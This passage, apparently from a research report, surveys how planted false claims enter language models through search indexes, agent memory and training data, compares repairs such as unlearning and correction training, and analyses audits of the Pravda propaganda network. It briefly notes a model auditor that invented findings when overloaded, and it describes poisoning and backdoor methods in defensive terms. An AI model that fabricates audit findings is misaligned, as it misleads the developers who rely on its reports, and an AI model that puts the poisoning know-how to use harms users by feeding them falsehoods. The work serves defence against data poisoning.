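A search system may keep its saved copy of a false page after the website owner deletes the original. Removing that copy from the index may leave copies on other sites, and a crawler may add the page again on its next visit. The operator therefore needs to remove all known copies and block the source or the specific claim from returning. RAGOrigin helps because it searches below the top *k*, where it can find planted texts that would move up after the first deletion.

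Systems may also store text they have generated from the page. A search service might save a summary that says the bridge opened in 1931, or reuse a saved answer without running a new search. Tracing methods that examine only the document collection would miss this stored text unless the operator included it. The operator should link each stored summary or answer to its source pages, so that deleting a page also removes anything based on it.

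An agent's saved notes create the same problem over a longer period. A note may lose the reference to the page it came from, so the date looks like something the agent established itself. Attackers can also target memory directly. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that retrieve past questions and solutions from a database and found that attacks designed for ordinary document search worked against them with few changes.

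To check a repair, the operator should clear or correct saved notes, disable cached answers and ask about the bridge in several ways. The test should include questions that depend on the date, such as the bridge's age, because they may retrieve different pages.

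## Removing a false belief from the weights

If the assistant still answers 1931 with retrieval switched off, cleaning the search index won't be enough. A common view is that the only cure is to retrain the model from scratch without the planted documents. That view follows from how researchers define success. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) describes the ideal repaired model as indistinguishable from one with the weights

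θ_r = arg min *L*(θ; *D* \ *D*_f)

where *D* is the training data, *D*_f is the set of documents to forget and *L* is the original training loss. But a definition of the goal doesn't show that retraining is the only way to get close to it, or that retraining always succeeds. An operator has several options:

| Repair | What the operator needs first | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the data and retrain | Nearly all the planted documents | New weights, clean if the filter missed little |
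| Return to an earlier checkpoint | A checkpoint saved before the first planted document | Clean, but without anything learned since |
| Train on corrections | The true answer | Changed, perhaps with traces of the false claim |
| Unlearn the planted documents | Many of those documents | Changed, perhaps with traces of the false claim |
| Patch activations | A clean model running on the same question | None |
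| Supply true documents | A suitable document for every relevant question | None |

### Retraining and rollback

Retraining removes only the poison that the operator finds. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cites earlier work in which retraining failed because unidentified poison stayed in the data and the new model learned the same trigger. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents and a filter catches 75% of them, the remaining 250 are as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. Implanting a plain false date probably takes more documents, but Sutradhar and Roger got almost the same belief rate from 100 documents per fact as from 500.

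Schoepf and Foster tried to remove a trigger from a trained model when they knew only some of the poisoned examples. Their method reduced the average accuracy loss caused by the repair from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Delta-Influence* (2024) notes that undoing poisoning is harder when nobody knows all the altered data.

An operator who returns to an earlier checkpoint doesn't have to search for individual planted documents, but does have to know when the first one entered training. Suppose an update used 100 billion tokens, the developer saved a checkpoint every 10 billion, and the first planted page came at 37 billion. The operator could return to the 30 billion checkpoint and repeat the last 70 billion tokens without the planted pages. If the poison entered early in pretraining, rollback takes nearly as much compute as starting again.

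The last checkpoint that answered 1913 may not be a safe one to restart training from. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a true capital could stay ahead of a false one even after its lead had almost disappeared. The operator should look for the point where the lead began to shrink, which may be well before the answer changed. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) proposes using a model's saved states for unlearning, which might preserve some of the later training.

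### Copying a clean model's activations

Churina and colleagues used activation patching to reverse some false preferences without further training. They gave the same question to a clean checkpoint and a poisoned one, and saved the clean checkpoint's activation at one layer for the last token of the prompt. They then put that activation into the poisoned checkpoint and let the remaining layers run. They counted a preference as rescued if ΔLL, the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one, rose from below zero to zero or above.

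Patching rescued at most 56.8% of the poisoned preferences. It worked best in late layers, around 19–24 in the 0.5-billion-weight model and 29–36 in the 3-billion-weight model. Replacing three neighbouring layers was not consistently better than replacing the best single layer. The largest average gain in ΔLL was about 2.0 in the smaller model and 4.3 in the larger. If the bridge question had a ΔLL of −2.08, a gain of 2.0 would leave 1931 slightly ahead, while a gain of 4.3 would put 1913 well ahead.

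Churina and colleagues conclude that strongly poisoned preferences are harder to rescue, but their correlations are difficult to reconcile with this. The correlation between a question's original score and its gain from patching was −0.74 in the larger model and −0.58 in the smaller one. On the axes they describe, this means that the most poisoned questions tended to gain the most. Those questions may still be hard to rescue, because they need a larger gain for the true answer to overtake the false one.

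An operator could not release patching as a repair, because it leaves the poisoned weights unchanged and the next visitor gets 1931 unless the operator patches again. Patching also needs a clean model to run on every question alongside the poisoned one, and an operator who has a clean model can simply use its answer. In a late layer, the copied activation already contains much of that answer, so patching partly replaces the poisoned model's output. The experiment is more useful for showing where in the network the false preference takes effect.

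### Training on the truth

Further training on true statements can be done without the planted documents or a clean model. Tian and Rizoiu tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using three sets of 11 countries with a separate training run for each set. The poisoned models were trained on false statements in place of all the true ones about those countries. These statements gave each country the capital of the next country in a cycle, so France might get Berlin and Germany might get Rome. Matched clean models were trained on true statements in the same positions.

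Both the clean and the poisoned models then received two kinds of further training, each lasting 2,048 updates, or about 2.1 million tokens. "Correction" included true statements about the targeted countries. "Replay" left those countries out, to show what extra training does by itself. Tian and Rizoiu compared the results with

Δ = (*G*_P,correction − *G*_P,replay) − (*G*_A,correction − *G*_A,replay)

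where *G* is accuracy in the game Guess the Capital, P is the poisoned model and A the clean one. A negative value means that correction, compared with replay, hurt the poisoned model more than the clean one.

In a second version, the training text mixed false statements with true ones. It had 1,000 false statements and 465 true ones for each country.

| Result for the poisoned models | False statements replaced true ones | False statements added to true ones |
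|---|---|---|
| True capital favoured on direct questions after correction | 96.4–100% | 98.8% |
| Game accuracy, before → after correction | 81.1–93.5% → 6.5–17.1% | 88.8% → 82.7% |
| Δ, in percentage points | −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 | −3.6 to +30.9 |

In the first version, correction fixed the poisoned models' direct answers but made them play the game badly. They averaged 10.8% after correction, below the 12.5% expected from picking one of eight cards at random, while clean models averaged 88.4% after the same correction. The poisoned models had played well before correction, so a remaining false belief can't fully explain the failure.

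The models hadn't returned to the false capitals either, which won on only 25 of 825 boards. On 696 boards, the model favoured the true capital in all five direct wordings and still led the game to a wrong card. The models' yes-or-no replies had become almost useless, because they answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and 49.0% of those where it wasn't. Even when the true and false capitals were in the same group, so that believing either one should give the same reply, accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 86.1% for corrected clean models. A repaired assistant might likewise give 1913 when asked for the date but fail when asked whether the bridge opened before the First World War.

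This result may not apply widely. Tian and Rizoiu started with nine combinations of model and type of fact, and only this one had clean models that could still play reliably after further training. Corrected Llama and Gemma models also lost the ability to make decisions, but so did their clean counterparts, which suggests that the training method caused the loss rather than the poison. The cycle of swapped capitals is also an unusual kind of falsehood, because each correction has to undo a link that involves another targeted country.

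The second version is closer to an attack through the web, where accurate pages remain in the training data. In that version, the models kept most of their game accuracy, and neither the poisoned nor the clean models were consistently more accurate. Some trace of the poison still remained after correction. The true capital's median lead over the false one was 4.5–5.1 in the corrected poisoned models and 12.9–16.8 in the corrected clean ones. When told to use the false capital, the corrected poisoned models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the corrected clean models.

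Correction changes direct answers quickly, and the change can last. In the second version, all 165 comparisons favoured the true capital after 512 updates, but only 9 did after replay. In smaller tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, neither model gave the false capital on any of 48 factual questions after training on a further 512,000 tokens that didn't mention the countries.

An operator can also put the correct fact in the context without changing the weights. In a pilot with one corrected model, stating the true capital in the prompt raised game accuracy from 43 of 55 boards to all 55, while adding an irrelevant fact instead gave 44. In the bushfire experiments, a correct account of the legal categories in the prompt removed the claim of arson arrests from all 12 answers, though three still gave a wrong number of charges. For the bridge, the system would have to retrieve the archive's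 page every time someone asks about it. If the search misses that page, the model answers from its weights and may say 1931 again.

### Unlearning the planted documents

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen documents without full retraining. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes exact methods as infeasible for large language models. One exact method, SISA, splits the data into parts and saves intermediate checkpoints so that the developer can retrain on only the affected parts. Its overhead is too high for models of that size. Approximate methods produce a model that is only close to one retrained without the chosen documents.

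A common approximate method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the documents to forget:

θ_new = θ + α∇*L*(θ; *D*_f)

where α sets the size of the step. Ordinary training subtracts this gradient to make the document's words more probable, while gradient ascent adds it to make them less probable. If the document says that the bridge opened in 1931, that year becomes less likely, but nothing in the formula favours 1913. The model might switch to 1932 or decline to answer. *RESTOR* (2024) provides a test for this. It trains a clean model on documents with false facts, applies an unlearning method, and then checks whether the model's original knowledge has returned.

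In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) used gradient ascent on nine summarization models fine-tuned on poisoned data. One of their four attacks changed a single name, date or number in a training summary so that it contradicted the article. To find such examples, they ranked the training data by estimated influence, kept the top fifth, and flagged summaries that didn't agree with their articles.

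At 10% poison, the top fifth contained 74–81% of the factually altered examples. The paper also reports that the complete detector found 86–90% of them. If the detector searched only that fifth, the second figure can be right only if it excludes altered examples outside it. When attackers spread the poison across examples with high, medium and low influence, the share found across all attacks fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

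The next table compares repairs for the factual attack. Recovery means that the model no longer showed the planted behaviour on new articles.

| Repair | Recovery | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the detected examples and repeat the fine-tuning | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Gradient ascent on the detected examples | 85.6% | 14 minutes |
| SISA | 76.0% | 22 minutes |
| Prune the neurons most active on poisoned examples | 70.1% | 8 minutes |
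| Unlearn examples chosen by TracIn, another influence method | 68.2% | 35 minutes |
| Train with limits on each example's effect | 59.5% | 25 minutes |

Gradient ascent barely reduced the quality of ordinary summaries, but it saved only four minutes over repeating the fine-tuning, which worked better. Computing the influence scores took another 14 minutes. Gradient ascent saved more time on the bigger models, where each round of unlearning took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours. The perfect score for retraining is hard to explain, since the detector had missed some of the poison.

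These results leave most of the bridge problem unsolved. Thota and Nilizadeh could detect a false date because the accompanying article gave the true one. A planted web page is internally consistent and comes with no true version to compare it against. They also tested whether summaries matched their articles but didn't test what the models could state from their weights, and they leave question answering to future work. All the poison came from fine-tuning, which a developer can repeat in full in minutes or hours.

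Results for other kinds of model also vary. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers and found that success depended heavily on the type of poisoning. One method kept the classifier's accuracy after unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images but not after unlearning 5,000.

Unlearning may also hide a claim without deleting it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which supposedly forgotten information came back after the question was reworded, translated or combined with a prompt designed to bypass the model's safeguards. The paper itself studies relearning, in which further training revives forgotten material, and argues that sentence structure is an overlooked cause. After using unlearning to remove the 1931 claim, an operator should therefore ask about the bridge in several languages and wordings, and repeat the tests after the next round of training.

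### Can an auditor find the belief?

Those tests assume that the operator already knows which claim to look for. Slocum and colleagues studied what happens when an auditor doesn't. They told models that someone had recently trained them on either true or false information and asked them to identify it. Models did poorly at this in a single reply, but much better when a second model, which didn't know the subject in advance, helped them work it out in conversation.

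Asking the model whether it held any surprising beliefs also worked well, probably because the synthetic training documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. An attacker's page that mentions the bridge's opening year in passing would not leave this clue.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives detection rates for different levels of access. The auditor was an AI agent that had to decide whether a model had been fine-tuned for harmful purposes, which is a different task from finding a false fact. The table shows how many attacks it detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models:

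| Auditor's access | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 1.4% |
| A standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All three | 35.6% |
| Questions, data and a benchmark with prompts to draw out hidden behaviour | 47.7% |
| The same, with a summarizing tool | 4.2% |
| The same, with a summarizing tool and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

With conversation alone, the detection rate here was barely above the false alarm rate, so an outsider with only a chat window is unlikely to discover an unknown planted claim by asking general questions. More tools didn't always help. Adding the summarizing tool cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, although the same combination detected 59.5% when the researchers allowed 5% false alarms.

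Searching a repaired model's answers for the planted detail can also mislead, because the model may give a different false detail instead. As training on the false bushfire posts continued, replies giving the planted figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3. Tian and Rizoiu also checked whether each reply put the number of people charged above 50 and whether it put it above 100, when the true number was 24. Wrong results across both checks rose from 78 to 86 of 96, because many replies had moved from 183 to 133. Neutral training also caused some upward drift, so the posts don't explain all of it.

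### Checking the answer against a knowledge graph

An operator who can't repair the weights can still try to stop the false answer before a visitor sees it. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a screen that compares a model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The screen flags any answer that claims a link the graph doesn't contain.

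The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Halfacree's *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*. Its F1 score was 85.7%. These figures imply that about 20% of the flagged content was not harmful. False alarms would make up a larger share in ordinary use, where harmful answers should be rarer than in a test.

The screen checks only the answer, so it can catch a falsehood from a poisoned web page or from poisoned weights, but it can't identify which one was the source. An operator could start to find out by running the flagged question again with retrieval off. The screen also depends on what the graph contains. Medicine has large, curated graphs, but few databases would list the year a small-town bridge opened. A screen that flagged every unlisted fact would flag most true statements about the town.

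### Filters and checks around each update

Data filters try to keep the false date out of the weights by removing documents before training, when removal is easy, but they have to recognize a plausible sentence as false. Methods that look for influential text can also have little effect unless they remove so much data that the model gets worse. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) removed the training examples that seemed most responsible for toxic language and retrained a small model. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made perplexity 21% worse.

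Keeping the documents and penalizing the model for predicting particular tokens worked much better. For the selected 2% of tokens, training lowered their probability instead of raising it, which cut toxicity by as much as a factor of ten. The same method could keep a useful article about the bridge while discouraging the model from learning "1931" in that sentence. Someone would first have to know that the date was wrong, and the method hasn't been shown to work on single facts.

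Having a language model read the new data might catch more errors, but only if the model isn't given too much to read. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to find absurd statements planted in academic documents. As the researchers gave it more to read, it began to report absurdities that it had made up. A filter that behaved this way would discard accurate pages and mislead the developer into thinking it was working.

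A developer can check the model itself without identifying bad documents, by recording ΔLL for a list of facts before each update and measuring it again afterwards. A fall from 6.0 to 0.5 deserves investigation even though the true answer still has the higher likelihood. The developer should compare the change with that of a control model trained for as long on trusted text, since any further training moves these scores somewhat. General benchmarks are a poor substitute for this check. When Tian and Rizoiu taught Qwen3.5-9B a false capital, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was only 0.31 points lower than after matching truthful training.

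This check covers only the facts on its list, which can't include every small-town bridge. A developer could extend it by extracting specific claims from the new data and testing those that contradict the old model's answers. Many of these claims would be genuine news, so a person would have to judge them or the developer would have to check them against a trusted source. Frequent, small updates make the work easier. If the model's answer changes from 1913 to 1931 during one week's update, the developer has only that week's documents to search and loses only that week's training by returning to the previous checkpoint.

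## The Pravda network: training data or web search?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the falsehood themselves, so they knew whether it was in the weights or in a document. Investigators of the Pravda network have to infer this from chatbots' answers. The network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government officials. It launched in April 2022 and is separate from the older site Pravda.ru.

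Few people read these websites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Yet the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, and concluded that they were probably meant for AI systems. It used the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic of publishing large amounts of text online so that large language models (LLMs) will repeat the claims in it.

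### Grooming and data voids

LLM grooming could work by getting text into a model's training data or into its search results. NewsGuard accuses the network of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but also explains how false text in training data could change a model's predictions.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, favour data voids over deliberate grooming as the explanation. A data void is a topic with few reliable pages, so a search returns poor ones. A chatbot that looks up an obscure claim about a laboratory in Armenia may find little except a Pravda article, whether or not anyone published that article to influence chatbots.

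Both explanations can apply to the same answer, since grooming concerns the publisher's purpose and a data void concerns what else is available. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a story that Russian state media spread in January 2025 about a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen, supposedly killed in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Inventing him created a data void that the story itself filled, because there were no accurate pages about him to compete with it. Chatbots from You.com and Meta repeated the story.

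Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets data voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin stories in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They would expect a campaign aimed at voids to concentrate on obscure topics. But a network that republishes nearly everything will also fill the voids its sources create, even without targeting them.

### Why the two audits disagree

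| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 (tests run in April) |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4, from two locations |
| Claims | 15 false claims spread by the network | 13 questions: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 about well-known claims, 5 about obscure ones |
| Prompts | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.6% (151) | 5% (21) |
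| Linked to Pravda sites | 12% (56) | 8% (34) |

The two audits found fairly similar rates of links to Pravda, but NewsGuard's rate of false answers was more than six times as high. Prompt wording is a likely reason. NewsGuard presented each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. When it asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the 32 answers they received linked to Pravda.

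NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for each kind of prompt. If its 150 neutral prompts had led to false answers 5% of the time, a rate of about 48% on the other 300 would have produced the same total. Both audits could therefore be accurate about what they measured.

Leading and malicious prompts also make the source harder to identify, because a chatbot can pick up a false claim from the question itself.

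The scoring rules differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They list 20 answers that linked to Pravda and called the claim unverified or described conflicting reports. Counting all 20 as false would raise their rate from 5% to about 10%. Some answers without Pravda links may have been just as ambiguous.

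The choice of claims explains less of the gap. Three of the 13 questions should have been easy for chatbots because they were about widely debunked claims, such as that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. But even if all 21 false answers came from the other ten questions, the false-answer rate for those ten would be only 6.6%.

Differences in web search may also have mattered. NewsGuard's ten chatbots included Perplexity, whose main purpose is to answer questions from web searches. Alyukov and colleagues let each of their four chatbots decide whether to search, but asked for a list of links, which may have encouraged searching. They ran their tests about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, so companies may already have blocked some Pravda sites. Sadeghi reports that when NewsGuard tested chatbots again in May 2025, some no longer cited Pravda but still repeated the claims,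 citing other Russian propaganda sites instead.

### What the links and dates show

All 34 Pravda links in the smaller audit appeared in answers to five of the 13 questions, and none appeared in answers to the three about well-known claims. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34, and for three questions it linked to Pravda in all eight runs. This pattern supports retrieval as the explanation, because a search for the same obscure claim is likely to return the same page each time.

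Alyukov and colleagues also treat the pattern as evidence against grooming, because they expect successful grooming to produce Pravda links for many kinds of question. That argument is weaker for training data than for web search. A model could repeat a claim it learned in training without linking to anything, so we can infer little from the absence of links about what the weights contain.

Many false answers did not link to the Pravda network. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers in the smaller audit and never linked to it. In NewsGuard's audit, at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no such link, because only 56 answers in total had one. These answers could have come from the weights, from other websites or from the prompt.

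Dates give clearer evidence. One chatbot told NewsGuard that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, so the answer almost certainly came from a search, as with Germain's hot-dog article.

Neither audit included a closed-book test, a removal test or a comparison with an older version of the model. The audits could also have used invented claims that no website had published as a control. If chatbots had accepted those claims as often as the Pravda network's claims, the network would explain few of the false answers.

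In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) did compare answers with and without retrieval, though for state media in general. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, and scored the English answers by their agreement with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media lowered agreement in 8 of 16 combinations of model and document collection, made no difference in 6 and raised it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia pages raised agreement in 7 of 8 combinations, partly because the answers were scored against Wikipedia. The experiment shows that state media can change answers through retrieval alone, although its models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are now old.

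### Archived, memorised or believed

*Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), by the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for evidence of the training route. DFRLab counted the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl. The number rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 in November 2025. The site's sitemap, a list of pages for crawlers, made the articles easy to collect.

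The low starting figure is further evidence that the false answers in early 2025 came mainly from search. Common Crawl contained almost no English text from the network when developers were collecting training data for the chatbots in those audits. The figure doesn't rule out training data as a source, because companies also run their own crawlers, and a model could have learned the same claims from the outlets that Pravda copies.

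Even 40,000 pages is few compared with the roughly 2 billion in each monthly crawl, and filters would remove many of them before training. Nobody has measured what share of Pravda pages pass these filters, but at the 5.5% rate that Graf and colleagues measured for pages with comment sections, about 2,200 would remain, spread over many subjects.

DFRLab used an article-completion test to find out whether a model had memorised propaganda, giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the original words. The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open base model with 405 billion weights. It is more likely to reproduce a memorised article than a chatbot trained to answer questions.

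The model completed almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that promoted a false claim about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced most of a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. But it failed to reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023.

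Long word-for-word copying is strong evidence that a model trained on the text, though possibly from a copy on another site. Archived pages don't always enter training data, as DFRLab infers from the Doppelgänger result, but a failed completion is weak evidence of this because a model can fail to complete text it trained on. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European model with 30 billion weights, reports a similar test on 965 documents known to be in the model's training data. Given the first half of each document, the model produced text that substantially overlapped with the second half in only 51 cases, 36 of which were computer code or parallel translations. Llama might likewise have trained on Doppelgänger pages without memorising them, especially if each appeared only once or twice.

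DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda network itself, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles were published later. Testing the model on those later articles would show only whether it could predict their wording without having been trained on them.

Even a successful completion doesn't show that a belief was implanted. A model that can finish an attacker's article about the bridge with "opened in 1931" might still answer 1913 when a visitor asks directly. To test for belief, DFRLab would have needed to ask about the laboratories without supplying the article, then measure belief depth.

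Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Waight and colleagues showing that state media can influence weights. In that study, continued pretraining on Chinese state media made models more favourable to China's government. But a model's intended audience is a poor guide to what it has absorbed. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) questioned four open models built on the same base model about ten Russian wartime narratives. When questioned in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted the narratives least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected them most strongly. Because the models were fine-tuned differently, these results don't show what the shared pretraining data contributed.

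### Is the training data already compromised?

DFRLab states that LLM training data "has already been compromised". Its evidence supports only the narrower claim that Llama had memorised at least one RT article that promoted a Kremlin falsehood. It doesn't show that any model trained on Pravda articles, or that the RT article made Llama assert the falsehood when asked a question.

There is much more evidence that other Russian state media enter training data. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state-controlled outlets in FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text that developers use for training. That total covers crawls from 2013 to 2025 and counts some articles more than once, but it is about 200 times DFRLab's count of English Pravda pages. Because the Pravda network mostly republishes such outlets, a developer who removed every Pravda page would leave many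 of the original articles in the data.

DFRLab also claims that retraining is the only remedy once harmful text has affected the weights. But in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, training on true statements corrected direct answers, sometimes with side effects. DFRLab cites the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments to support its warning, but those documents planted a backdoor, not a false claim.

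DFRLab is also too optimistic about retrieval when it suggests blacklisting the offending domain. The network keeps adding domains, and NewsGuard's May 2025 audit showed that chatbots can find the same claims on other sites.

The developers of TildeOpen removed text from Pravda domains and from sanctioned Russian outlets before training. They also filtered Russian-language text on subjects where Russian law restricts publishing, such as the war in Ukraine and LGBT rights. They say they know of no earlier model whose developers filtered state propaganda in this way. But they haven't tested the model for political bias, so it isn't clear how much the filtering changed its answers.

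### Audits from 2026

In July 2026, Euronews reported on a study by the British think tank Demos of another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. Researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and put them to five models in English, German and French (Nilsson-Julien, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*).

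In 16.6% of answers, the model endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. The sum of the first two figures isn't a rate of false answers, because an answer can omit the sanctions without repeating a falsehood.

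This evidence mainly supports the retrieval route. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), a summary by one of the study's authors, reports that the 3,000 answers cited the operation's material through 437 different links. Many of the links led to sites that repeated one another, so a single source could look like several. Ruling out a contribution from the weights would still require a closed-book comparison. OpenAI also objected that the researchers had tested a retired model through its developer interface, not the public version of ChatGPT.

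Two other studies measured which sources chatbots use. A March report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). In September, Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Three gave full summaries with quotations and links, sometimes after finding pages that mentioned the sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

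Both results are evidence of retrieval, but neither measures how often chatbots gave false answers. A chatbot may cite a state outlet to report what a government said, and the users in the September test had asked for those outlets by name. So the 57% figure doesn't show that the problem had grown since NewsGuard's 33.6%.

### From search results to training data

A page that now influences answers only through search can influence a later model's weights. Most simply, a crawler archives the page and a developer includes it in the next training set. The growth in Common Crawl between 2024 and 2025 makes this more likely for the Pravda network, particularly with smaller developers who rely on public archives and filter them less carefully.

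Other websites can also carry the claim into training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X. If a Wikipedia editor relies on a Pravda article, the article's claim may enter training data through Wikipedia even if the developer has blocked every Pravda domain. Sadeghi reports that Russian and Chinese state media have quoted chatbot answers to support unproven stories. A false answer that came from a web search can become part of a new article, which another crawler may collect.

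Data voids can form in training data too. In the English crawls that Li and colleagues studied, state-controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the later increase came after independent public broadcasters began to block crawlers. These figures use each outlet's 2025 classification for every year, but the 2022 classifications show a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. State media of all kinds still made up less than 1% of English pages. The share was much larger in some smaller languages, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur, and a few outlets could have more influence on what a model learns in those languages.

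A chatbot that found the Truth Social story through search in 2025 might therefore have a successor that learned it in training and repeats it with search switched off. Researchers could test for this with an open base model trained on crawls from 2025 or later. Without supplying any documents, they could ask it about obscure claims that only the network had published, some from before its training data ended and similar ones from after. If the model accepted the earlier claims more often, but a version trained without the network's articles or copies of them did not, that would be evidence that the articles had changed the model's weights.
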